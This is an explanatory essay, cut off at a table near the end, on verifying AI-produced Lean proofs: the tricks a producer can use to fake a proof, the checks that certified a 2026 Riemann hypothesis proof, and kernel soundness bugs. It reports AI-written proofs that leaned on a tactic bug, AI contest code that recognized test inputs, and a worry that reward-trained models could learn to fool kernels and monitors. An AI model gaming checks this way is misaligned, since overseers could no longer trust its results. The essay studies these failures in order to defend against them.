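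In April 2025, someone noticed that several proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean, weren't actually proofs. They used a tactic that searches the library for a suitable theorem. In an old version of Lean, when the search failed, the tactic sometimes inserted the placeholder `sorry` without the usual warning. Niels Voss, a Lean user, included this in a list of known incidents in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion started by Rute (2025).

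A producer can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof:

```
axiom shortcut : IsEven 7
theorem seven_even : IsEven 7 := shortcut
```

These lines compile without a warning. The kernel correctly accepts them, since the theorem does follow from the axiom. Adding an axiom can also be legitimate, as when a producer openly assumes a published theorem that is too hard to formalize. Even so, Rute thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

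The producer can avoid axioms altogether by changing what the statement means. Suppose a file defines `IsEven n` as ∃ k, n = k, leaving out the 2. Every number is then "even", and ⟨7, rfl⟩ is a valid proof of `IsEven 7`. This is easy to notice in a two-line file, but the definition could be thousands of lines away from the theorem. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that a file can even redefine the natural numbers or the basic operations on them. The file can then prove a different statement that looks exactly like Fermat's last theorem.

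About 290 of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. According to mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena post, the code for around 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

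Compiling a Lean file also runs programs its producer wrote, since tactics are programs and a file can define new ones. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking one Lean proof, warns that malicious code could spoil the verification or destroy files. Buzzard put Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's last theorem in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, before trying to compile it. Such code can also interfere with Lean's record of what it has proved. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used such code to "prove" False, a statement from which anything follows, and Lean's list of the axioms used in the proof showed nothing unusual.

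### The recommended procedure

According to the Lean manual, the double check marks that an editor shows beside a proved theorem are enough for everyday work. When the proof's producer is not trusted, Lean users do four further checks.

The quickest is to list the axioms. The command `#print axioms seven_even` traces everything the proof uses and would report `shortcut`. It also reports `sorry`, which Lean treats internally as an axiom, so it would have exposed the false DeepSeek proofs. Most proofs in Mathlib use some or all of three standard axioms:

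- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound` lets related objects count as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

Mathematicians use the ideas behind all three axioms without comment. AI-written proofs often use a fourth axiom, which comes from `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a compiled program and accepts its output. A reader who accepts this axiom has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel, and Lean users have several times exploited compiler bugs to prove False this way. The proofs Harmonic announced from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used `native_decide`, so Kim Morrison, a Lean expert, checked the uses by hand and concluded that they were fine.

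Listing the axioms isn't enough, as Limperg's trick shows, because the command runs in the same environment that the producer's code may have altered. The solution is to export the proof with lean4export, a program that writes out every definition, statement and proof term as plain data. The exported file contains no tactics and nothing to run, so the producer's code can't affect a checker that reads it. If that code has added an unchecked "theorem" to Lean's records, the checker will find no valid proof for it.

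The reader also needs a statement of the theorem written by someone other than the producer. That person puts it in a short "challenge" file with `sorry` as its proof, and a program compares the statement with the theorem in the export. The program has to compare the definitions as well as the wording, because the theorem reads `IsEven 7` in both files even when the definition of `IsEven` has been altered in one of them.

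This is easiest for well-known problems, whose statements are often in Mathlib already. Timothy Chow pointed out in Rute's discussion that it is much harder for an ordinary lemma in a preprint, because a referee first has to check that the Lean version matches the prose.

Finally, the reader runs several independent checkers on the export. These are separately written versions of the kernel, so a fault in one is unlikely to be in another. Chris Bailey wrote one of them, nanoda, in Rust, while the official kernel is in C++. A website called the Lean Kernel Arena tests the checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

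Lean's *Comparator* combines most of these steps. It compiles the producer's files in a sandbox, exports the proof, compares the statement with the challenge, checks the axioms, and runs the official kernel and, if the user wants, nanoda. The Lean community had wanted a tool like this for some time. Rute (2025) had asked for a checker that might reject a few valid proofs but would never accept an invalid one. In December 2025 he still described Comparator as in beta at best and didn't know whether anybody used it. By August 2026 Anthropic was calling it the standard validation tool.

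### Seventeen million lines

In the December 2025 discussion, Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could paste a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into a text box. The site would either congratulate them or show them what was wrong. A proof arrived less than a year later, but it was too long to paste into a text box.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is a complex number with real part greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, there is a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the standard estimate.

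On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He announced it in a four-page note, but the proof itself was only in Lean. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its length as 17,374,215 lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. So he couldn't vouch for it the way journal editors expect an author to.

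The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. It followed four questions that Buzzard had set out in the Xena post eight days before the release. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Most of the detail comes from a public log by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he had published results for nearly every check by 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

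#### The statement

Sutherland confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, `RiemannHypothesis`. It states that if the zeta function (`riemannZeta` in Mathlib) is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes s = 1 because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign the zeta function a value at 1, the only point where it is mathematically undefined.

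*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the definition and the theory behind it the year before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had since gone over the definition. An existing definition is better protection than a careful reading afterwards, because neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll had also used the theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classic result about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions had been badly wrong.

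#### Compiling the code

Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules (Lean files) without an error. He also compared 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 files from other supporting libraries with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte. Without this comparison, a producer could have supplied a slightly altered Mathlib in which `riemannZeta` was defined as an easier function.

According to the joint statement, dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of that proof.

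A reader can check the proof without compiling any code, because the export contains the complete proof and anyone can download it and run a checker on it. If the checker accepts the file and its theorem matches the challenge, it doesn't matter whether the person who prepared the file was honest. Compiling the published Lean code only shows that it matches the exported proof.

#### Matching the theorem to the statement

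Community members wrote a challenge file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche each compared the file with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. Con-leche confirmed all five theorems in Sutherland's challenge.

The five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Lean's environment contained 15 axioms, all from Lean's core. The other 12, including the one behind `sorry`, are harmless because the proofs don't use them.

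#### Checking the proof

The table shows the main checks in Sutherland's log as of 22:05 UTC on November 20. A thread is one of the calculations that a computer runs at the same time.

| Checker | What it read | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 175,187 modules, one by one | Accepted | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Full export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
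| lean4lean | 175,187 modules, one by one | Accepted | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Official kernel | Full export | Still running | Uses only one thread |

The full export for con-leche contained 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations, including the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses. Five modules at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it.

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean stopped without giving a verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Rute had asked for checkers to do this when they reach something they can't handle. The newer con-leche in the table supports that kind of definition.

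The log and the joint statement differ on two of the checkers. The statement of November 21 lists the official kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export. But according to ENTER.CO, Sutherland's run of the official kernel on the export was still going on November 22, and con-ron was one of the two checkers that had declined the export when he tried them. Those results presumably came from other people's runs. The certification doesn't depend on them, since nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the whole export and the official kernel had accepted every module separately.

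### What was certified

The joint statement certifies one theorem by name, the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it. The other four theorems in Sutherland's log include the corresponding result for all Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that carry information about primes with a particular remainder. An example is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

It concerns how the primes split between those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and those that leave a remainder of 3. The pattern of signs repeats every four numbers, with a zero at each even number. Mathematicians call such a pattern a Dirichlet character and its period the modulus. The theorem covers every character and every modulus.

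Many news reports said that Alpöge had proved the "generalized Riemann hypothesis". Some mathematicians use that name for a hypothesis about a much larger family of functions, including those that come from elliptic curves, but Sutherland states that in his log it refers only to Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also mentions the extended Riemann hypothesis, which usually refers to the zeta functions of larger number systems. He expected to prove that one with more time, so it isn't part of what anyone checked.

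Certification is also separate from the million-dollar prize. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that on November 22 the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### What a reader still has to trust

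The statement `RiemannHypothesis` takes one line, but it relies on Mathlib's definitions of the complex numbers, the zeta function and much else. People need to check these definitions first, because a proof checker cannot determine whether they are the ones mathematicians mean. According to Head Topics, Sutherland also tested the theorem by using it to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A badly wrong definition would probably have made some of these impossible to derive.

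Trusting a proof checked by Lean also means trusting Lean's logic, which is a type theory. Bertrand Russell discovered in 1901 that careless reasoning about sets leads to a contradiction. Type theory was one of two remedies, and the other was the set theory that most mathematicians now accept. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Someone who trusts set theory and those assumptions therefore has little additional reason to doubt Lean's logic.

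The checkers may have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how an AI-assisted false proof got past both the official kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda in July 2026. This required two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The checkers in the table are also less independent than their number suggests, because lean4lean's design is partly copied from the official kernel's and it had the same bug. In the Riemann case, the best safeguard against such bugs is con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

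Hardware faults are a smaller concern here, because a memory fault might spoil one run but is very unlikely to produce the same file on dozens of machines and the same result from several programs. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero". Nobody can test this estimate, just as nobody could test the Kepler referees' 99%, but unlike the referees, these programs finished checking the proof.

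Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the company whose AI system found the proof also supplied the software that launched the tests. A suspicious reader might therefore distrust his log, but he also published the files, the commands and a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone could repeat the checks without Claude.

He estimated that con-leche needs a 7.7 GB download, about 50 GB of memory and under four minutes on 64 threads. A laptop can't meet these requirements, but a rented server can. A reader without such a machine still has to trust someone else's report that the check succeeded, but that report can come from someone other than Alpöge or Anthropic.

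## What if the proof checker itself is wrong?

A reader who checks a proof with Lean's kernel has to trust the kernel instead of the producer, and the kernel, like any program, can have bugs. A bug that lets a proof checker accept a false statement is called a soundness bug. One is enough to make every verdict doubtful, because a false statement can lead to a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. A producer who found such a bug could use it to "prove" both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

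The fault can lie in the logic, in the kernel or in the software around the kernel. If the logic's rules lead to a contradiction, even a perfect program would accept false theorems. Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, a 1971 ancestor of Lean's logic, because it included a type of all types. Lean and Rocq arrange their types in levels so that no type can contain itself.

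A kernel bug is a mistake in the program that applies the logic's rules. The logic may be consistent, but the program leaves out a check that the rules require.

Faults in the surrounding software can make Lean report a false theorem as proved even when the kernel works correctly. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes one such fault, which the security company Trail of Bits found in 2026 while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. For one operation on text, Lean's compiled code gave a different answer from the operation's logical definition. The company used this contradiction to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's last theorem. The proof relied on the tactic `native_decide`, so anyone who listed its axioms would have seen an extra one. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

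### The record before 2026

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues estimated in 2020 that people had found about one a year. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu reported that it allowed certain circular definitions, which led to a contradiction.

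Lean's record looked better. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) says that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its whole release history. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) says that people had found very few in Lean's checkers before 2026.

These records depend on both the quality of the kernels and how hard people looked for bugs. Most users were writing proofs in good faith and would rarely have run into a soundness bug, because triggering one usually takes a definition that nobody would write for any other reason. Finding such a definition takes patience and a close reading of the kernel's code, and by 2026 AI models were good at both.

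### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude to search for soundness bugs in proof checkers. The search found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. This was encouraging for Lean, but one unsuccessful search with the models of early 2026 doesn't prove that its kernel is sound.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it.

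In his postmortem, Leonardo de Moura traces this to two unrelated bugs. The forum user skybrian quotes him at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug in the official kernel involved nested definitions. For example, a tree is a node together with a list of smaller trees, so its definition refers to lists of trees. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating a simpler auxiliary one. If part of the original didn't affect how members of the type are built, the auxiliary definition left it out, and the kernel never checked that this part made sense. Lean's front end, which turns source code into terms for the kernel, does check it, so the bug mattered only when a program sent a definition straight to the kernel.

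Nanoda made that check but omitted another. Its author, Chris Bailey, had already fixed the omission after Jeremy Chen reported it, so Kumar's file passed only a week-old version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found at the same time because models had just become strong enough to find them.

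On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. In the release note, they warned that the bug could get past Comparator and urged anyone checking untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well (Lean, 2026).

More soundness bugs followed, and Lean's release notes of August 10 list fixes for five, including the July one, and for a possible sixth. Three of the five couldn't affect anyone using Comparator, and the other two could affect only Comparator users who didn't also run an outside checker such as nanoda. The fixed official kernel still accepts all of Mathlib, so nothing in the library depended on the bugs.

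### When do two checkers fail together?

People usually defend using several checkers by arguing, as Hindustan Times does, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. This is true of accidental errors, but a file can also exploit a different bug in each program, as Kumar's did. He could combine the two bugs because the official kernel failed to inspect an expression that the old nanoda would accept.

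Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of containing a bug that a determined producer can find and use. If the bugs are independent, the chance that two checkers both have one is 1%, and the chance that five all do is 1 in 100,000. But better AI models make bugs easier to find in every checker at once. If the chance for each checker rises to 50%, the chance that all five have such a bug is about 3%. These numbers are only illustrative, and they overstate the danger a little because one file may not be able to exploit bugs in different checkers.

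Checkers can also share code, as lean4lean does with the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* and *Checker "nanobruijn"* both describe programs built from nanoda's code, and Claude wrote all the changes for nanobruijn. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, an AI agent wrote that checker from scratch in a new programming language called Vow. Checkers written by the same AI model may make the same mistakes even when they share no code.

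Some parts of Lean's logic are also hard to get right. In late November, Lean's Kernel Arena published results covering 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs. Nine of the checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, for a total of 29 mistakes. Six of the nine, written in five languages, accepted the same invalid proof, which again involves a nested definition. If the 29 mistakes had been spread at random across the tests, the chance of six checkers accepting the same proof would have been less than 1 in 10,000. Some of the six are evidently related, but a shared ancestor is unlikely to explain why all six made this mistake.

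The weakness in July was that the producer could choose the file after studying both programs. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton blame the July failure on "shared architectural blind spots". That describes lean4lean, which inherited the bug, and the cluster in the arena, but not nanoda, which had made the check that Lean's kernel missed.

The reader also has an advantage, because a published file can't change and she can recheck it years later with programs that didn't exist when the producer wrote it. Lean (2026) notes in slides from June that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. In July, the official kernel and an old version of nanoda agreed on Kumar's file, and the problem came to light only when someone ran an up-to-date nanoda, which disagreed.

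### How much belongs in the kernel?

Paulson titled his post about Kumar's file *Why is it all in the kernel?* He writes that he isn't gloating, since a monstrous bug might turn up in any proof assistant tomorrow. But Isabelle's kernel contains no code for nested definitions. Programs outside the kernel translate them into simpler ones and prove that the translations behave correctly, and the kernel checks those proofs. A mistake in such a program normally produces an error message instead of a false theorem. Lean 3 also translated nested definitions outside its kernel, but Lean 4 moved the translation inside.

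Breitner's experience supports Paulson. He had always found the theory of nested definitions plausible, but he thought the kernel's complicated bookkeeping for them was a likely place for bugs. In August he announced lean-inductive-models, a tool that rebuilds any such definition from five basic types, including equality, pairs and the natural numbers. It also produces ordinary Lean proofs that the rebuilt version follows the same rules. A checker in the arena called ind-models, presumably based on this tool, takes only 7% more computing time than the official kernel to check Mathlib. If that holds up, speed is not a strong reason to keep the code for nested definitions in the kernel.

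A smaller kernel would still not be a guarantee, as Isabelle's trouble with circular definitions shows, but it would be easier to prove correct.

### Checkers that come with a proof

After the July bug, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers and began simplifying the logic to make this easier. The arena grew quickly. In the forum discussion started by Rute, Breitner counted only five checkers in February. But he thought the real solution was a verified checker, one with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

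Carneiro had been working toward this for years with lean4lean, which is written in Lean so that people can prove theorems about it. By 2024 he had proved parts of it correct, but in the summer of 2026 he still hadn't finished the theory behind it, and Breitner looked for a quicker way.

On July 30 he asked Claude to change nanoda so that it would justify every step using set theory. The idea was to interpret each Lean expression as a set. The set for a term must be a member of the set for its type. A statement is a type, and the set for a false statement has no members. So if every accepted proof corresponds to a member of the set for its statement, the checker cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

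This version could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner abandoned it because producing a set-theoretic argument for each step of each proof made it too slow. His later checker, con-leche, doesn't need these arguments because the program itself only has to be proved correct once. The correctness proof is relative to set theory and covers every file con-leche will ever read, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

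The table shows how con-leche compares with some other checkers in the arena. None of those listed accepted an invalid proof.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Computing time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 | 150 | 34 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 16 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 40 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 | 144 | 17 min |
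| con-ron | Rust | 94 | 144 | 10 min |
| con-agua | Assembly | 94 | 144 | 11 min |

Con-leche gave no verdict on the three invalid proofs it didn't reject. Withholding a verdict is safe, though inconvenient for someone with a valid proof that uses an unsupported feature. Con-ron and con-agua have the same scores as con-leche, so they presumably follow the same design. But a correctness proof for one program doesn't automatically cover a rewritten version, because rewriting can introduce mistakes.

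Con-leche's own proof leaves a gap too. It covers the program as written in Lean, but the computer runs machine code that a compiler produced from that program. A fault like the one Trail of Bits found, where compiled code disagreed with its definition, could make the machine code behave differently from the Lean program.

Candle, a checker that Kumar helped to write, closes this gap for a different proof assistant. It is a verified version of HOL Light, and its correctness proof extends to the machine code. Thomas Hales's team used HOL Light for much of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Kumar's company uses Candle, which gave him a commercial reason to publicize the bug in Lean, though the bug was real. Candle can't replace con-leche, because it checks proofs in HOL Light's simpler logic and can't read a Lean file.

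### The assumption that remains

A proof that con-leche never accepts a falsehood has to start from some assumptions. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If Lean could prove, with no extra assumptions, that a checker for the whole of Lean's logic never accepts a proof of False, it would prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules that out unless Lean is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

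Carneiro cites his earlier proof, which gets this extra strength from an assumption about set theory. It shows that Lean's logic is consistent if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent when mathematicians add any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sizes so large that the usual operations on smaller sets cannot reach them. Most set theorists believe the assumption, but nobody can prove it from the standard axioms. A still stronger theory could justify it, but that theory's consistency would be open to the same question.

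Verifying the checker still greatly improves the reader's position. She no longer has to trust that thousands of lines of recent code contain no mistake. Her main assumption is that set theory is consistent, and mathematicians have examined it for about a century without finding a contradiction. An AI model can search a kernel for a missing check in an afternoon, but finding a contradiction in set theory would be a major mathematical discovery.

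Relying on a proof of con-leche that is itself in Lean is also somewhat circular. The arena uses con-leche's own Lean files, which presumably include its correctness proof, as one of its tests. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept the files, two reject them and seven give no verdict. The two that reject them also reject other valid proofs. Con-leche is one of the 27, but its acceptance is weak evidence, since a faulty checker might well accept a faulty proof about itself. The other 26 acceptances are better evidence, because Breitner wanted a working checker and had no reason to write the proof to exploit bugs in the others.

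### Will anyone exploit a bug unnoticed?

DeMillo and Lipton think that verified checkers only move the problem. They quote the claim on Lean's home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" and argue, as Yu and Jia do, that each checker needs another to check it. They also cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a hidden flaw into a program without leaving a trace in its source code.

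They are right that the slogan is too strong. But a reader doesn't have to trust the language model that found the argument or the step that turned its output into Lean, though they list both as things she must trust. To compromise the other checkers in the arena, a hidden flaw of the kind Thompson described would have to affect the compilers for C++, Rust, Haskell, C# and several other languages. It still wouldn't affect con-agua, which is written in assembly language and needs no ordinary compiler.

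Their most serious warning is about a "Single Point of Collapse". If one false theorem gets into a shared library, people can use it to prove anything, and later proofs will inherit the mistake. This is a danger for a library that nobody rechecks, but 25 checkers in the arena, including con-leche, have accepted the whole of Mathlib. If con-leche's correctness proof is right and its compiled code matches the program, Mathlib contains no false theorem of this kind.

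Two people who work with formal methods have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts for a while. One of them expects that within a year somebody will publish an AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator and attracts at least two experienced Lean users, who will take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. He points out that companies train AI models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. Such training has often taught models to cheat, and a model that can fool both the kernel and its maker's monitoring systems might fool people too.

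The other, who writes and reviews programs for Mathlib, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that people will notice in time. Any attack on the kernel has to go through the exported file, which Lean users can examine in many ways. In Kumar's case, simply writing the faulty definition back out as ordinary source code produces an error. The Mathlib reviewer worries most about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, since AI systems can now easily write 100 million lines of code.

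Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. He is well placed to know, but he could not have seen an exploit that nobody noticed. An earlier case also complicates his claim. The false proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2 in 2025 depended on a bug in a tactic, and nobody is known to have asked the model to look for one. It may have stumbled on the bug and kept using it because Lean accepted the proofs.

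The bet also covers proofs that contain no exploit but whose formal statement doesn't match the intended claim. Neither con-leche nor any other checker in the arena would detect the mismatch.

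## How do we know that the theorem checked is the theorem meant?

No proof checker can test statement fidelity, the match between a formal statement and the theorem people have in mind. Mismatches are easy to miss because a faulty formal statement can look almost the same as a correct one, even when it is much easier to prove.

### Three slips in statements about primes

It follows from a 19th-century theorem, Bertrand's postulate, that each prime after 2 is less than twice the prime before it. For example, the next prime after 7 is 11, which is less than 14. In Lean with Mathlib, the statement looks like this, without its proof:

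```
theorem next_prime (p q : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (hq : q.Prime) (hpq : p < q)
    (gap : ∀ r, p < r → r < q → ¬ r.Prime) : q < 2 * p
```

The first three assumptions are that p is prime, q is prime, and p is less than q. The fourth, `gap`, is that no prime r lies strictly between them.

Suppose the writer types ≤ instead of < twice in `gap`. The assumption is now that there are no primes from p to q inclusive. But p itself is a prime in that range, so no two numbers satisfy all the assumptions. Lean then accepts a one-line proof:

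```
absurd hp (gap p (le_refl p) (le_of_lt hpq))
```

This line works because p would have to be both prime and not prime, and a contradiction implies anything. The same line would also prove that q is less than p, or that q is 0.

Another writer might rule out any whole number between p and q, when only primes should be ruled out. The only primes with no whole number between them are 2 and 3, so the theorem would then cover a single case, that 3 is less than 4.

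The third slip swaps the order of two quantifiers, "for every" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). A much deeper theorem states that there is a fixed number c such that, for every N, two different primes larger than N differ by at most c. Yitang Zhang first proved this in 2013, with c equal to 70 million. According to Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped lower that bound to 186 in September 2026. The formal statement begins ∃ c, ∀ N. If it began ∀ N, ∃ c, c could be different for each N. For N = 100, a producer could pick the primes 101 and 1009 and let c be 908. The reversed statement therefore follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

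The kernel would accept correct proofs of all these faulty statements, with no `sorry` and no unusual axioms. A comparison with a separate challenge file would also succeed if that file contained the same mistake.

### The constant in the Kepler conjecture

Kallel and El Louadi give a historical example of the quantifier problem. The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales proved that inside a large sphere of radius r, a packing's density is at most π/√18 + c/r, where c/r allows for boundary effects. In 2017 Scharf observed that c depends on the packing. Kallel and El Louadi write that the intended statement needs one constant for all packings.

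Scharf's paper is about the book in which Hales laid out the proof for formalization, but the theorem in the formal proof has its quantifiers in the same order. In both, for every packing there is a constant c that works for every r ≥ 1.

This order is good enough for the conjecture as people usually state it. Each packing has a fixed c, so c/r shrinks toward zero as r grows, and the density over all of space can't exceed π/√18. The order matters for a container of a fixed size. If r is 1,000 and some packing has a c of a million, the theorem only limits its density to about 1,000, which is useless because no density exceeds 1. So the formal theorem establishes the Kepler conjecture but doesn't give a uniform bound for finite containers, though a hurried reader might think it does.

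Hales stated the theorem for finite containers to avoid formalizing density as a limit, and he was open about this. A reader then has to take the limit informally. That takes one line here, but for other theorems the step from a convenient formal version to the familiar one may be harder.

### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer, writing about computer programs, gave a general reason why formal checking can't settle such questions. A proof can show that a program meets a formal specification, because both are formal objects. But the behavior of a physical machine is not a formal object, so no proof can establish that the machine will do what the specification requires.

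Kallel and El Louadi apply this to mathematics. Suppose someone wants to prove that a formal statement S matches an informal question Q. The proof needs a formal version of Q, called S′. Lean can compare S with S′, but showing that S′ matches Q is the original problem again. Adding more formal versions doesn't help, because a person eventually has to judge that one of them means what mathematicians mean.

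This seems right about proof. But Kallel and El Louadi also conclude that no tool can do this job even in principle, which doesn't follow, because Fetzer's argument is about formal derivations. An AI model that reads a theorem in prose and in Lean and reports a difference is making a fallible judgment, as a human reader does, rather than producing a derivation. Researchers can measure how often it is wrong.

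The argument is also weaker for mathematics than for machines. A textbook definition of a prime number is already nearly exact, and mathematicians agree that 9 doesn't satisfy it. Translating such a definition into Lean leaves much less room for error than predicting what a machine will do, since a machine can overheat or wear out.

### What counts as evidence of a match

Fetzer's argument leaves room for strong evidence short of proof, and some of it is easy to get. The primes 7 and 11 should satisfy the assumption `gap`, since 8, 9 and 10 aren't prime. Both faulty versions fail this test, the first because 7 is prime and the second because 8 lies between 7 and 11. The primes 7 and 13 should fail the assumption, because 11 is between them. Testing examples like these would not expose the reversed quantifiers, since both versions are true for every N. A reader could catch that mistake by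 trying to derive a consequence, such as a single c that works everywhere, and finding that she can't.

Tests are better evidence when the producer hasn't seen them. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, rechecked the five leading entries in a contest for fast matrix software, in which some participants used AI coding agents. All five had passed the contest's tests but failed on some new inputs from the same generator. Four contained code that recognized the kinds of input the generator produced. These were numerical programs, but a producer could tailor a Lean definition to known test cases in a similar way.

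Another test uses known equivalent forms of the theorem, as Sutherland did for the Riemann hypothesis. A further test is to have two people formalize the same notion separately. Bhavik Mehta described on the Lean forum how he did this for an AI-written proof about the abc conjecture. He and a colleague had written their own definitions before any AI system was involved, and he checked that the AI system's definitions matched them. One definition was of the radical of a number, which is the product of its distinct prime factors. The radical of 12, for example, is 2 × 3 = 6.

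Agreement of this kind can be very informative. Suppose two people each have an independent 10% chance of getting a definition wrong, and two wrong versions turn out to be equivalent one time in ten. Then both are right 81% of the time, and they agree on a wrong version 0.1% of the time. If Lean confirms that their versions are equivalent, the chance that both are wrong is about 1 in 800. These figures are only illustrative, and agreement means less if both copied the same textbook or used the same AI model. Still, a second formal version can be useful even though it doesn't end Fetzer's regress.

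### Small statements with many definitions

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a person would have to read to check the statements in OpenAI's August release. The ten proof files total about 20.6 MB. The twelve challenge files, which contain only the statements and the definitions they need, total 55.6 KB, so the proofs are 379 times as large. noze, a company that examined the same repository on its blog, also counts twelve main statements.

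A person can read that much in a few days. What makes it hard is that the twelve files introduce 218 definitions of their own to state 38 theorems. The number varies a lot:

| Statement file | Local definitions |
|---|---|
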